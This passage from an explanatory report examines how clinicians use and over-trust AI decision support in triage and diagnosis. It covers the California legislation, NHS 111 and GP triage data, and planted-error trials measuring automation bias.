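California's legislature went further. Liz Ortega, who introduced Assembly Bill 2575, told Capitol Weekly that workers were in a "double bind" because they could be blamed for following a machine that was wrong and face retaliation for overriding it. *AB 2575* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill as it stood in April, describes a broader draft that would have barred employers from using technology to replace or limit a worker's professional judgment. It would also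 have required them to tell staff how each tool worked and what its limits were. Hospital and physician associations objected that the bill would burden long-established tools such as basic medication alerts. The committee removed the ban on replacing judgment, and the disclosure rules were gone by the time the bill reached the governor.

The final text of the bill, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), would have barred employers from retaliating against a worker "based solely on" the worker's decision to override clinical decision software or rely on it. Workers would still have had to meet the standard of care and follow their employer's written policies, except any policy that required them to accept the software's output.

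If the bill had been law and a nurse in Beebe's position had refused to draw the blood, the hospital could have argued that she broke an ordinary written procedure and that the alert was only the trigger. She could have replied that a procedure requiring nurses to act on every alert is a rule against overriding it. The bill did not clearly settle who was right. The word "solely" would also have helped an employer who could point to a second reason for the discipline, such as lateness. Because the bill covered only artificial intelligence, it might not have applied to an alert based on a simple fixed rule.

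Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026. His objection, as Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) explains, was that the state's Labor Commissioner would have to decide questions about clinical standards beyond the office's expertise. The final text was meant to avoid this by not requiring the commissioner to rule on whether the worker had met those standards. But the objection still has some force, because it would often be hard to tell punishment for an override from punishment for bad care without judging the care. Lawmakers could answer it by having the nursing board advise the commissioner on clinical questions.

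On the same day, Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1979, which requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgment when decision software informs care. It also bars AI from independently doing work that the law reserves for licensed professionals. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the president of the California Nurses Association called the signing of the labour-backed bills historic, while the head of the state's labour federation said that work remains on human oversight in health care. A California nurse can now argue that a hospital that punishes every override has not taken reasonable steps, but she lacks the specific protection from retaliation in the vetoed bill.

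## Triage by telephone, online and in the emergency department

The nurses who disputed sepsis alerts and staffing scores already knew their patients. Triage happens earlier, when staff must decide who needs help first based on a few minutes of information or only a phone call.

Under-triage leaves a seriously ill person waiting. Over-triage, or rating a patient as more urgent than they are, takes up an ambulance or doctor that someone else may need. INFORMS (2026), a society for operations researchers, notes that underestimating a risk can be fatal, while overestimating it may only mean some extra tests.

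How cautious triage should be depends on how much worse it is to miss an emergency than to assess someone urgently without need. Suppose a service considers one missed emergency as bad as 50 unnecessary urgent assessments, and let p be the chance that a caller has an emergency. The service should then treat the caller as urgent when 50 × p is greater than 1 − p, which happens when p is above 1 in 51, or about 2%. A service that follows this rule will send urgent help to many people who turn out to be fine, so a high rate of over-triage is not in itself a sign of bad software or careless staff. The ratio falls when a service is busy, because an unnecessary dispatch can delay an ambulance to a real emergency.

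### NHS Pathways and the call handler

NHS 111 is England's telephone line for urgent problems that are not life-threatening. Its call handlers are not clinicians, but they can send an ambulance themselves, as *To what extent do callers follow the advice given* explains.

Handlers work through questions from software called NHS Pathways. According to *An analysis of NHS 111 demand for primary care services*, the software groups its questions by symptom, such as chest pain or headache, and is not meant to diagnose. The questions continue until the handler reaches a condition that the caller's answers don't safely rule out. The software then gives a disposition, which is the type of service the caller needs and how soon they need it. For example, the handler might send an ambulance if a man's answers about his chest pain don't rule out a heart attack, or advise him to see a GP within three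 days if they rule out the dangerous causes.

Clinicians work alongside call handlers and can advise them or take over a call. Some services also have a clinician recheck certain ambulance and emergency department outcomes before they take effect, a step known as revalidation.

*Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice* covers 3.6 million calls about adults between 2013 and 2017. Call handlers sent an ambulance in 11.5% of calls and advised 6.6% of callers to go to an emergency department. They advised most of the rest to look after themselves or see a pharmacist or GP. Among callers who went to an emergency department, hospitals admitted 38.2% of those given urgent advice and 39.2% of those given less urgent advice, which at first sight suggests that the sorting achieved little.

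However, that comparison leaves out callers who did not go to an emergency department. About 69% of callers given urgent advice went, compared with 10.8% of the others, and many of that 10.8% had probably become sicker. Across all callers, these figures imply that hospitals admitted about 26% of the urgent group and 4% of the rest. The advice therefore did separate sicker callers from healthier ones, but it missed many people who needed admission.

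*Accuracy of telephone triage for predicting adverse outcomes in suspected COVID-19* measured missed cases and false alarms among 40,261 patients who called NHS 111, mostly in spring 2020. Within 30 days, 1,200 of them had died or needed organ support. NHS 111 had directed 890 of these patients to an ambulance or an urgent assessment, a sensitivity of 74%, and the other 310 to self-care or a non-urgent assessment. It had also directed 15,035 patients who did not become that ill to an ambulance or an urgent assessment, about 17 for each of the 890. Some of the 310 may have been only mildly ill when they called, because Covid-19 often worsened over days. But using each patient's last call before death or organ support raised sensitivity only to 77%.

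These figures don't separate the calls a clinician took over from those a handler finished alone, so they can't show what clinicians added. To measure the value of revalidation, a service would have to record both the software's outcome and the clinician's for the same call, then follow up the patients whom clinicians moved to a less urgent outcome. The number of cancelled ambulances is a poor substitute, because it counts a wrongly cancelled ambulance as a benefit.

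NHS 111 also has an online version, where patients answer the questions themselves. In a test with written cases, *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* found that the online service failed to send one of the five emergencies to hospital. For acute angle closure glaucoma, which can cause blindness, it advised speaking to an NHS 111 nurse. The nurse could have corrected the error, but patients who consult a chatbot on their own have no nurse to do this. In February 2026, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reported that OpenAI's consumer health tool under-triaged 52% of the emergencies in a set of written cases.

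### Cardiac arrest calls in Copenhagen

A bystander who starts chest compressions can keep someone in cardiac arrest alive until the ambulance arrives. The emergency dispatcher can explain how, but first has to recognise the arrest from what a frightened caller says. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, a 2025 review, reports that dispatchers miss up to a quarter of arrests during the first call.

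Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested whether software could help. Copenhagen's dispatchers are nurses and paramedics with six weeks of extra training. While they talked to callers, the software analysed the speech and recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. When the probability crossed a threshold, the researchers randomly assigned the call to one of two groups. In one, the dispatcher saw a conspicuous alert on screen; in the other, the software recorded the alert without showing it. Dispatchers could ignore an alert, but if they heeded it, they were supposed to send an ambulance and a doctor's vehicle immediately.

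The researchers then used Denmark's cardiac arrest registry to find out which calls had been real arrests.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Real arrests that triggered an alert | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Dispatcher missed the arrest | 22 | 32 |
| Dispatcher began instructions for chest compressions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |
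| Average time to the alert | 1.39 minutes | 1.33 minutes |
| Average time to the dispatcher's recognition | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes |

The software had flagged every arrest in the table, so a dispatcher who acted on every alert would have recognised all 318 in the first group. Dispatchers missed 22 of them despite a correct warning on the screen. At the other group's miss rate, they would have missed about 30. The alerts therefore seem to have prevented about eight of those 30 misses, though this difference could be due to chance. The alerts appeared about 20 seconds before dispatchers recognised the arrest, but they did not speed up recognition.

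Dispatchers had good reason to doubt the alerts, because 82% were false. When dispatchers suspected an arrest on their own judgment, they were right 56% of the time. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* notes that the software gave no reasons for its alerts. A dispatcher could not tell whether an alert was based on the caller's description of strange breathing or on a misheard word.

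However, Blomberg and colleagues calculate that if dispatchers had acted on every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests over 16 months and sent 1,519 more ambulances at full urgency, an increase of 2.7%. That is about 28 extra ambulances for each additional arrest, which would be worthwhile under the 50-to-1 ratio in the earlier example. The case for sending them is weaker if a service counts survivors rather than recognised arrests, because many people whose hearts stop die even when a bystander starts compressions early.

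The trial could also easily have missed a real improvement of two or three percentage points in recognition. Its planned size was based on an expected rise of 10 points, the gap between software and dispatchers in an earlier study. But dispatchers who saw no alert already recognised 90.5% of these arrests, so the largest possible gain was 9.5 points.

Of the 1,110 cardiac arrests in calls that the software processed, it recognised 85.0% and dispatchers recognised 77.5%. Most of that advantage disappeared when dispatchers had to decide whether to believe the alerts. More accurate software would not have preserved the advantage unless it also raised far fewer false alarms or gave dispatchers a quick way to check, such as a prompt to ask again about the patient's breathing.

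### Suggested levels in the emergency department

The most common triage scale in US emergency departments is the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from level 1, the most urgent, to level 5. Nurses assign levels 1 and 2 to patients who may be in immediate danger, and choose among levels 3 to 5 by predicting how many resources, such as blood tests and scans, a patient will need. A patient with a sprained ankle who needs only an X-ray would usually be level 4. ACEP Now's *Data driven approach yields new approach for emergency department triage* (2023) says that the scale relies heavily on intuition. *Evaluating Large Language Model‐Assisted Emergency Triage* adds that a nurse's first impression of a patient as stable can lead to a rating that is too low.

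Software can suggest a triage level from the information the nurse collects. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, existing illnesses and how the patient arrived. It estimates three probabilities: that the patient will die in hospital or need intensive care, that they will need emergency surgery, and that they will need admission. If either of the first two is high, the tool suggests level 1 or 2. Otherwise, it suggests level 3, 4 or 5 based on the probability of admission. The nurse sees the suggestion within seconds, with reasons in plain language, and may assign a different level.

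In a study first reported in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Taylor and colleagues compared 180 days before and after the tool's introduction at three emergency departments in one US health system. The nurses' final ratings changed considerably.

| Level assigned | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 (most urgent) | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| 4 or 5 (least urgent) | 23.9% | 35.4% |

The tool's main effect was to move patients out of level 3, the middle level. Level 3 patients often wait longest, while departments can send those at levels 4 and 5 to a fast-track area that doesn't need beds. The median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes, and Levin and colleagues attribute 15.6 of the 19 minutes to the tool after adjusting for other changes. The departments also saw 9.6% more patients.

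The shift suggests that nurses accepted many of the tool's low ratings. It doesn't show how often they disagreed, or whether they were right when they did. An agreement rate would measure only how often they disagreed, and it would count raising a patient from level 4 to level 2 the same as lowering one from level 2 to level 4.

Shorter stays are a benefit only if the extra low ratings were correct. The economic analysis does not test this by comparing the periods before and after the change for how many patients rated 4 or 5 went on to need intensive care or emergency surgery. The hospital also has a financial interest in the answer, since the extra patients added $12.6 million to its operating margin by one accounting method, though only $0.9 million by another. Levin works for Danaher Diagnostics. Because the study is a before-and-after comparison, other changes could account for some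 of the difference, especially as it began in 2021, when the pandemic was still changing who came to hospital.

Other studies suggest that software can match or beat nurses at some parts of triage. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* cites an accuracy of 75.7% for a model called KATE and 59.8% for nurses. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, triage nurses in a 2025 study by Nover and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York correctly predicted whether a patient would be admitted 81.6% of the time, and a machine-learning model did so 85.4% of the time. The study involved more than 500 nurses and nearly 50,000 visits, according to *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

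Adding the nurse's prediction of admission to the model's did not improve it, which suggests that, on average, the nurses knew nothing useful about admission that the model lacked. If the same were true of urgency, having nurses review the software's suggestions would add little. But whether someone will be admitted is a different question from how long they can safely wait, and an average over 50,000 visits can hide a few patients whom a nurse would have saved by noticing that they looked grey.

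Randomised evidence is scarce and not always credible. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 18,000 adults at a busy Istanbul hospital to AI-supported triage or one of two conventional scales. The odds of dying in the emergency department were 61% lower with AI than with the Manchester scale. It is hard to see how changing the order of treatment could have so large an effect. The narrow confidence interval, 0.32 to 0.47 for the odds ratio, also implies roughly 500 deaths among the 12,000 patients in these two groups, an extremely high number for an emergency department. Other hospitals should not expect a similar benefit until someone repeats the result.

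### Online requests to general practices

General practices in England have to offer patients an online request form. According to *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026), patients submitted 2.7 million requests this way in October 2023 and 8.3 million in October 2025. Staff have to decide which requests need a doctor that day. Some practices use software that suggests how urgent each request is, and a clinician or receptionist then confirms or changes the suggestion.

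Human sorting also fails. *Digital tools for online consultation in general practice*, a July 2024 report on England's online request tools by the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), describes a patient who filled in a form about a skin problem and mentioned a history of skin cancer. A GP telephoned and made a non-urgent referral, which was right for the type of cancer the GP suspected. While waiting, the patient sent a second request because the problem was getting worse. This form described signs of a more aggressive cancer but did not mention the patient's history of skin cancer. Administrative staff marked it as routine because they assumed that specialists were already following the patient. Two weeks later, a GP suspected the more aggressive cancer and urgently referred the patient, who needed complex surgery.

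Non-clinical staff read and sorted both forms but did not connect the second with the first. The local investigator told HSSIB that contributing causes included the tool's questions and the way it worked with the system that held the patient's history. A clinician might have made the same mistake with the same form.

HSSIB found few reports of serious incidents involving these tools, but practice staff described cases of actual or possible harm that they had not always reported. The low count is therefore weak evidence that the tools are safe. GPs also worried about over-treatment, since a doctor who can't examine the patient may prescribe antibiotics just in case.

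Even when clinicians review every request, the order in which they read them matters. If software ranks requests by urgency and clinicians start at the top, a request rated too low may wait until the end of the day, which may be too late to protect the patient.

Clinicians who review a request don't necessarily use the software's assessment. *Integrating AI-based triage in primary care*, a 2025 interview study, found that Swedish staff often only glanced at the AI tool's report, and that those who read it were mainly interested in the patient's own description. Reading that description is probably a better check than confirming the software's rating, because the clinician starts from the same evidence as the software and can reach a different answer. The focus on the description also means that the rest of the report has little influence on care.

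### What tests of online triage have measured

Alamoudi and colleagues looked for studies of real patients using triage tools in primary care and found four, all of rule-based tools.

| Country | What the tool was compared with | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | Nurse's triage | 17.2% | 29% |
| Canada | Doctor's triage | 2% | 27% (emergency department patients only) |
| Netherlands | Telephone nurse's triage | 11% | 8% |
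| United States | Emergency department visits within 48 hours | 12.5% (2 of 16) | Not reported |

The rates differ partly because the studies used different definitions. The Canadian researchers counted a low rating as under-triage only if it could have caused harm. The Finnish tool rated 151 of 877 patients as less urgent than a nurse did, but the researchers classed 97.6% of its ratings as safe because they judged most of the lower ratings acceptable. They reviewed the 21 unsafe ratings individually and found none that had compromised safety. None of the four studies directly measured harm to patients, and none tested whether the tool made more mistakes for some groups, such as older people.

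There is even less evidence on newer software. *AI Triage in Primary Care* (2026) describes a review of 22 studies of AI triage. Nineteen used real patient data from hospitals and emergency departments, and none used real patient data from primary care. The ISRCTN registry's *AI triage in general practice* lists a trial of the AI triage feature in PATCHS, an online request system. The University of Manchester protocol randomly assigns at least 40 English practices to switch the feature on immediately or later. The trial tests whether the feature reduces delays for urgent patients, a more useful outcome than agreement with a nurse.

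### Booking patients without review

*The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation* (Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues, July 2026) says that people still make the final decisions in AI-supported triage in the NHS and that full automation is not widespread. But a few practices already let software book patients without prior review. Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues expect to finish their own evaluation at the end of January 2027.

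The Groves Medical Centre in New Malden, on the edge of London, introduced one such system, Smart Triage, in autumn 2023. A patient answers questions online, and the software assigns the problem a level of urgency and a type of clinician. The patient then chooses from the appointments the software offers. If a patient phones instead, a receptionist asks the same questions and enters the answers.

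*AI-powered triage boosts patient access* (Griffiths, 2024) reports an NHS-funded evaluation in which the wait for a bookable appointment fell from 11 days to three and same-day appointments fell by 69%. According to Management in Practice, the software allocated 91% of appointments without staff or clinical intervention. These are substantial gains for patients who had struggled to get through on the phone. However, waiting times would probably not reveal whether the software had given a few seriously ill people routine appointments.

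The health care regulator, the Care Quality Commission, inspected the practice in October and November 2023, just as the system was starting. Its *Inspection Evidence Table* rated the practice inadequate, mostly for failures unrelated to software, such as poor management of medicines, infection control and staff training. But it also identified three problems with the triage system.

The software did not use the alerts on patients' records, which told staff about adjustments a patient needed. The way the practice had set it up also made it likely to send some patients to prescribers who were not doctors for problems outside those prescribers' documented competence. When inspectors asked for the practice's own safety assessment, which English rules require, they received one written by the developer. The practice said it could not supply any others because a member of staff was on leave.

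A receptionist who knows the patients and staff might have caught the first two problems without any clinical judgment. When a practice removes the person who booked appointments, it loses this knowledge unless someone builds it into the software.

The Care Quality Commission's *The Groves Medical Centre* (2025) rates the practice good, says it is no longer in special measures, and reports that it has amended its triage system to fix early problems. But the report also notes that only 34% of patients in a 2024 survey found it easy to contact the practice through its website, compared with 48% nationally.

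Practices have a reason to skip the review, because reading requests takes up time that doctors could spend with patients. *GP Practice saved 30 hours a week, £163,000 a year* (GP Triage, 2026) reports that Langton Medical Group freed up four GP sessions a week by switching to automatic triage. GP Triage sells a similar system, and this is its account of one customer.

Patients booked in by software still see a clinician, unlike patients whose prescriptions are renewed by software alone, so the main danger is the wait before the appointment. A practice could measure this danger by counting the patients who went to an emergency department while waiting for a routine appointment, and those the clinician sent straight to hospital when they were seen. It would need the same counts from before it introduced the software, because receptionists and GPs also put some seriously ill patients in the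 wrong queue.

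## Trials that planted errors in AI advice

In a planted-error trial, researchers pick cases whose answers they know, make the AI advice wrong in some of them, and score the clinicians' decisions. Without such a test, a practice may not learn how often its staff miss the mistakes of triage software until a patient comes to harm. Lyell and colleagues ran a planted-error trial with medical students and drug alerts in 2017. Later trials have tested qualified doctors on diagnosis and treatment, and others have planted errors in drafted messages.

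The measured harm from wrong AI advice depends on the trial's comparison group. Suppose doctors get 70% of cases right on their own, 80% with correct advice and 60% with wrong advice. Comparing wrong advice with no advice gives a loss of 10 points, which is how much worse the doctors did than they would have with the software switched off. Comparing wrong advice with correct advice gives a loss of 20 points, because it also counts the help that correct advice would have given.

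### The Lahore trial

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial that researchers at Lahore University of Management Sciences and several of the city's hospitals ran between June and August 2025. The participants were 44 physicians from medical institutions in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on large language models that covered writing prompts and judging the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six short written cases. They could use their usual references, and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o.

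The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to see ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations and 22 to see recommendations with serious errors planted in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in each group chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

*Trust or Verify*, the trial's registration (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), describes the scoring. For each case, the physician named three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the single most likely diagnosis and up to three next steps. Partly correct answers earned partial credit. Three physicians who did not know which group each participant was in scored the answers.

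| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Score for the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The loss was larger for the top diagnosis, probably because a physician who chose the wrong one could still earn points for sensible findings and tests. The trial had no group without AI, so the 14 points combine the harm of the errors with the loss of good advice. It can't show whether the second group did worse than it would have without AI.

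### What the average hides

Both groups saw the same unaltered advice in three of the six cases. If both scored 84.9% on those three, the second group must have scored 61.7% on the three cases with errors to average 73.3% overall. The loss on a case with an error is then 23.2 points, twice the raw difference between the groups. Doubling the adjusted difference instead gives a loss of 28 points, or about 37 for the top diagnosis.

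The planted errors could not mislead the 30% of physicians who did not consult ChatGPT. If those physicians lost no points, the other 70% must have lost an average of about 40 points per flawed case to produce the overall average loss of 28.

These calculations assume that an error in one case did not affect the others. But a physician who noticed a serious mistake in the second case might have stopped trusting ChatGPT in the third, where it was right. Part of the loss would then have come from the unaltered cases, and doubling it would overstate the effect of a single error.

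Scores were also much more spread out in the group with planted errors, with a standard deviation of 30.5 points compared with 19.7 in the group without them. This is consistent with some physicians rejecting an error and losing few marks, and others following it and losing most of their marks.

The loss per flawed case is more useful than the average loss because it can be applied to other error rates. If the advice were wrong in one case out of 20 and performance fell by 28 points in those cases, average performance would fall by only 1.4 points. A hospital that tracked the average would hardly notice, but the affected patients would be as badly off as they would be at a higher error rate.

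### Doctors who kept trusting a useless predictor

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians notice that an AI tool is misleading them when they can see what happens to their patients, as they often can in practice. In two online experiments, 223 physicians each saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, one at a time. An AI system had supposedly classed 30 as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug worked equally well in both groups in the first experiment and did not work at all in the second.

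At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89.3% | 78.3% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients given the drug | 55.7% | 36.8% |
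| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |
| Average rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating for "low sensitivity" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' own choices made the false labels look right. On these averages, a physician would treat about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, and about 19 of the 30 would recover. The same physician would treat about 17 of the "low sensitivity" patients, and about 14 of that whole group would recover. The "highly sensitive" group had more recoveries only because more of its patients got the drug. To detect that the labels were false, the physician had to compare only the treated patients in each group, and their recovery rate was 70% in both. The false label led to about five fewer recoveries in the "low sensitivity" group.

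The ratings in the second experiment are harder to excuse. A typical physician left about 19 "low sensitivity" patients untreated and saw about 13 of them recover, the same rate as with the drug. Chance is unlikely to explain an average rating of 47, or of 68 for the favoured group, although with so few patients it could make a useless drug look somewhat effective to some physicians.

The physicians arguably had good reason to trust the label. They knew nothing about the disease, and the instructions did not mention whether anyone had validated the system. Doctors usually do well to follow an established classification rather than abandon it after a few dozen patients. Vinas and colleagues accept that this may explain which patients the physicians treated, but argue that their ratings should still have reflected the recoveries they had seen. That seems right, especially for the second experiment,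 because the physicians were rating the drug and had all the information they needed to judge it.

In the first experiment, physicians who thought the system more reliable, or who felt more positive about AI in general, did not differ detectably from the others in their pattern of giving the drug. An earlier study by the same team found the same among members of the public. The experiments had no group of physicians without labels, so they show that the labels influenced physicians but cannot show how well the physicians would have learned on their own.

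### Earlier trials with mammograms and chest X-rays

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms, to give the radiologists reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

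| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These losses are larger than in Lahore, but they don't show how many mammograms the radiologists would have rated correctly on their own. Diagnostic Imaging notes that the study had no readings without AI.

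Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, did include cases without AI advice. They showed 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states written cases and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked them to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. A standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, and a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. About four-fifths of the 14.2-point gap between the two models was therefore harm from the biased model's advice, and the rest was the missed benefit of the standard model.

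The Hospitalist reports that the harm came mainly from a fall in specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed conditions the patients did not have.

Doctors' accuracy may depend less on whether advice is labeled "AI" than on whether it is correct. In a 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues, humans wrote all the advice, but the researchers labeled some of it as AI-generated. Wrong advice made doctors less accurate whether they thought it came from an AI or a human, according to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026).

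### Do explanations help?

Regulators had suggested that AI models should explain their predictions, so that clinicians could spot a bad one. Jabbour and colleagues tested this by giving half of their clinicians images that marked which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on. These images should have revealed the biased model's flaw. In patients over 80, for example, they showed that it relied on low bone density, which is unrelated to the cause of respiratory failure, as the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes. Clinicians who saw the images still lost 9.1 points with the biased model, compared with 11.3 for those who didn't, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

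Written explanations might do better, because a doctor can follow an argument more easily than a highlighted patch of an image. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. They left GPT-4's errors uncorrected. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). A diagnosis alone, or a ranked list of five diagnoses with short reasons, did not clearly improve accuracy.

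When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists adopted the diagnosis in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the diagnosis alone. These figures offer little support for Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct errors. Part of the gain probably came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. The gain was no longer significant when the researchers included only cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format.

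The ranked list was the worst format when the advice was wrong. Radiologists adopted its top diagnosis in 80.0% of the cases where both that diagnosis and the explanation were wrong. Doctors normally think through a list of possible diagnoses, so the format may have made that work seem already done.

Citations can also make physicians more likely to accept AI advice, whether it is right or wrong. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that advice from a language model raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians who were wrong on their own adopted the model's correct answer 34% of the time when it came without a citation and 77% of the time when it came with one. When the physicians were right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 92% of the time without a citation and 35% of the time with one.

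Physicians seem less easily misled than the public by a persuasive AI explanation. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes an experiment with images of skin lesions. Laypeople's accuracy fell by 14.6% when they saw a wrong AI answer and by 21.1% when a written explanation came with it. Primary care physicians were more resistant to explanations that conflicted with their own judgment. Explanations made the physicians' confidence a better guide to whether they were right, but did not make them more accurate than the AI's answer alone did.

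### Do experience and training help?

More experienced radiologists did better in the mammography trial, but even the most experienced misread more than half of the wrongly labelled images. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with written breast-imaging cases, also found that more senior trainees were much less prone to automation bias, with an odds ratio of 0.09. That estimate comes from only 20 residents, so the true effect could be much smaller.

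The physicians in the drug experiments had practised for an average of 13 years in one experiment and 11 in the other, but they behaved like members of the public. This is compatible with seniority helping radiologists read mammograms. A senior radiologist has seen thousands of mammograms and can compare the suggestion with the image, but nobody has experience of an invented disease. Hospitals should probably expect seniority to help more with common conditions than with rare ones, where doctors are more likely to want advice.

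Errors still got through in the Lahore trial even though all the physicians had taken a 20-hour course. Because there was no untrained group, the trial can't show whether physicians without the course would have done worse.

### Warnings and confidence signals

Lahore University of Management Sciences began a follow-up trial in January 2026, registered as *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, with a planned enrolment of 50 physicians. Physicians are told how accurate ChatGPT-5.1 generally is, and each of its recommendations is given a colour to show how confident they should be in it. Because physicians get both remedies together, the trial cannot separate their effects.

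There is some evidence that a general warning helps. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 175 university students played clinicians and sorted tissue samples with the help of a flawed AI, and a warning about its errors reduced the bias they picked up from it. But a similar warning did not protect the medical students in Lyell and colleagues' experiment. A general warning doesn't show which recommendation to doubt, and a busy doctor can't recheck them all.

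A colour for each case gives such a clue, but it can do harm when it is wrong. Suppose doctors would catch 50 of 100 wrong recommendations without a signal. With the signal, suppose they check red recommendations carefully and catch 90% of the errors, but glance at green ones and catch only 20%. If the signal marks 70 of the 100 errors red, doctors catch 63 of those and 6 of the 30 marked green, or 69 in total. If it marks only 30 red, they catch 27 of those and 14 of the 70 marked green, or 41 in total, fewer than with no signal. Under these assumptions, the signal must mark at least 43 of the 100 errors red for doctors to catch more than they would without it. Marking good advice red also takes up doctors' time and may lead them to reject some of that advice.

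Radiologists seem to look less closely when software raises no concern. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a July 2026 study in which 10 readers assessed 60 cases without AI, and again six weeks later with a commercial tool that marks suspicious areas. For cancers that the tool had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they also fixed their gaze on these images slightly less often. However, they correctly cleared more of the healthy patients whom the tool had flagged than they had without it. Clinicians might also check less closely when software approves a wrong diagnosis.

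Clinicians could also form an opinion before seeing the advice. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians saw the label before they had decided anything. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made an initial assessment and then saw an AI's suggestion. They showed clear automation bias at a rate of about 7% and were reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first view, even when those suggestions were correct. Deciding first therefore protects doctors from bad advice but also leads them to reject some good advice.

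Dratsch suggested other remedies in an interview with the RSNA, the radiologists' society that published the mammography trial. They include showing the probability of each output and making sure that users feel accountable for their decisions. A wrong probability misleads users just as a wrong colour does. Accountability is harder to assess. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists it among the factors that affect the size of automation bias, but doctors are already legally responsible for what they sign, so a hospital may not be able to make them feel much more accountable.

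### How well the results apply to real patients

Vignette trials could overstate or understate the harm that wrong advice does in practice. A doctor in a clinic can catch an error by examining the patient, ordering a test or seeing them again next week. The stakes are also higher, which ought to make doctors more careful. For these reasons, vignettes probably overstate the harm. But the Lahore physicians had an average of 12 and a half minutes for each case and no other work. Time pressure did not make automation bias more common among the pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions*, but it appeared to make the resulting errors worse, so an unhurried trial could understate the problem.

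*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a study in real clinics, found no sign that doctors copied AI assessments. A computer program did little better than chance at telling the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. This is some reassurance about ordinary use but weak evidence about errors, because a doctor who had independently reached the chatbot's view would write the same note anyway, and nobody had planted mistakes to see whether doctors caught them.

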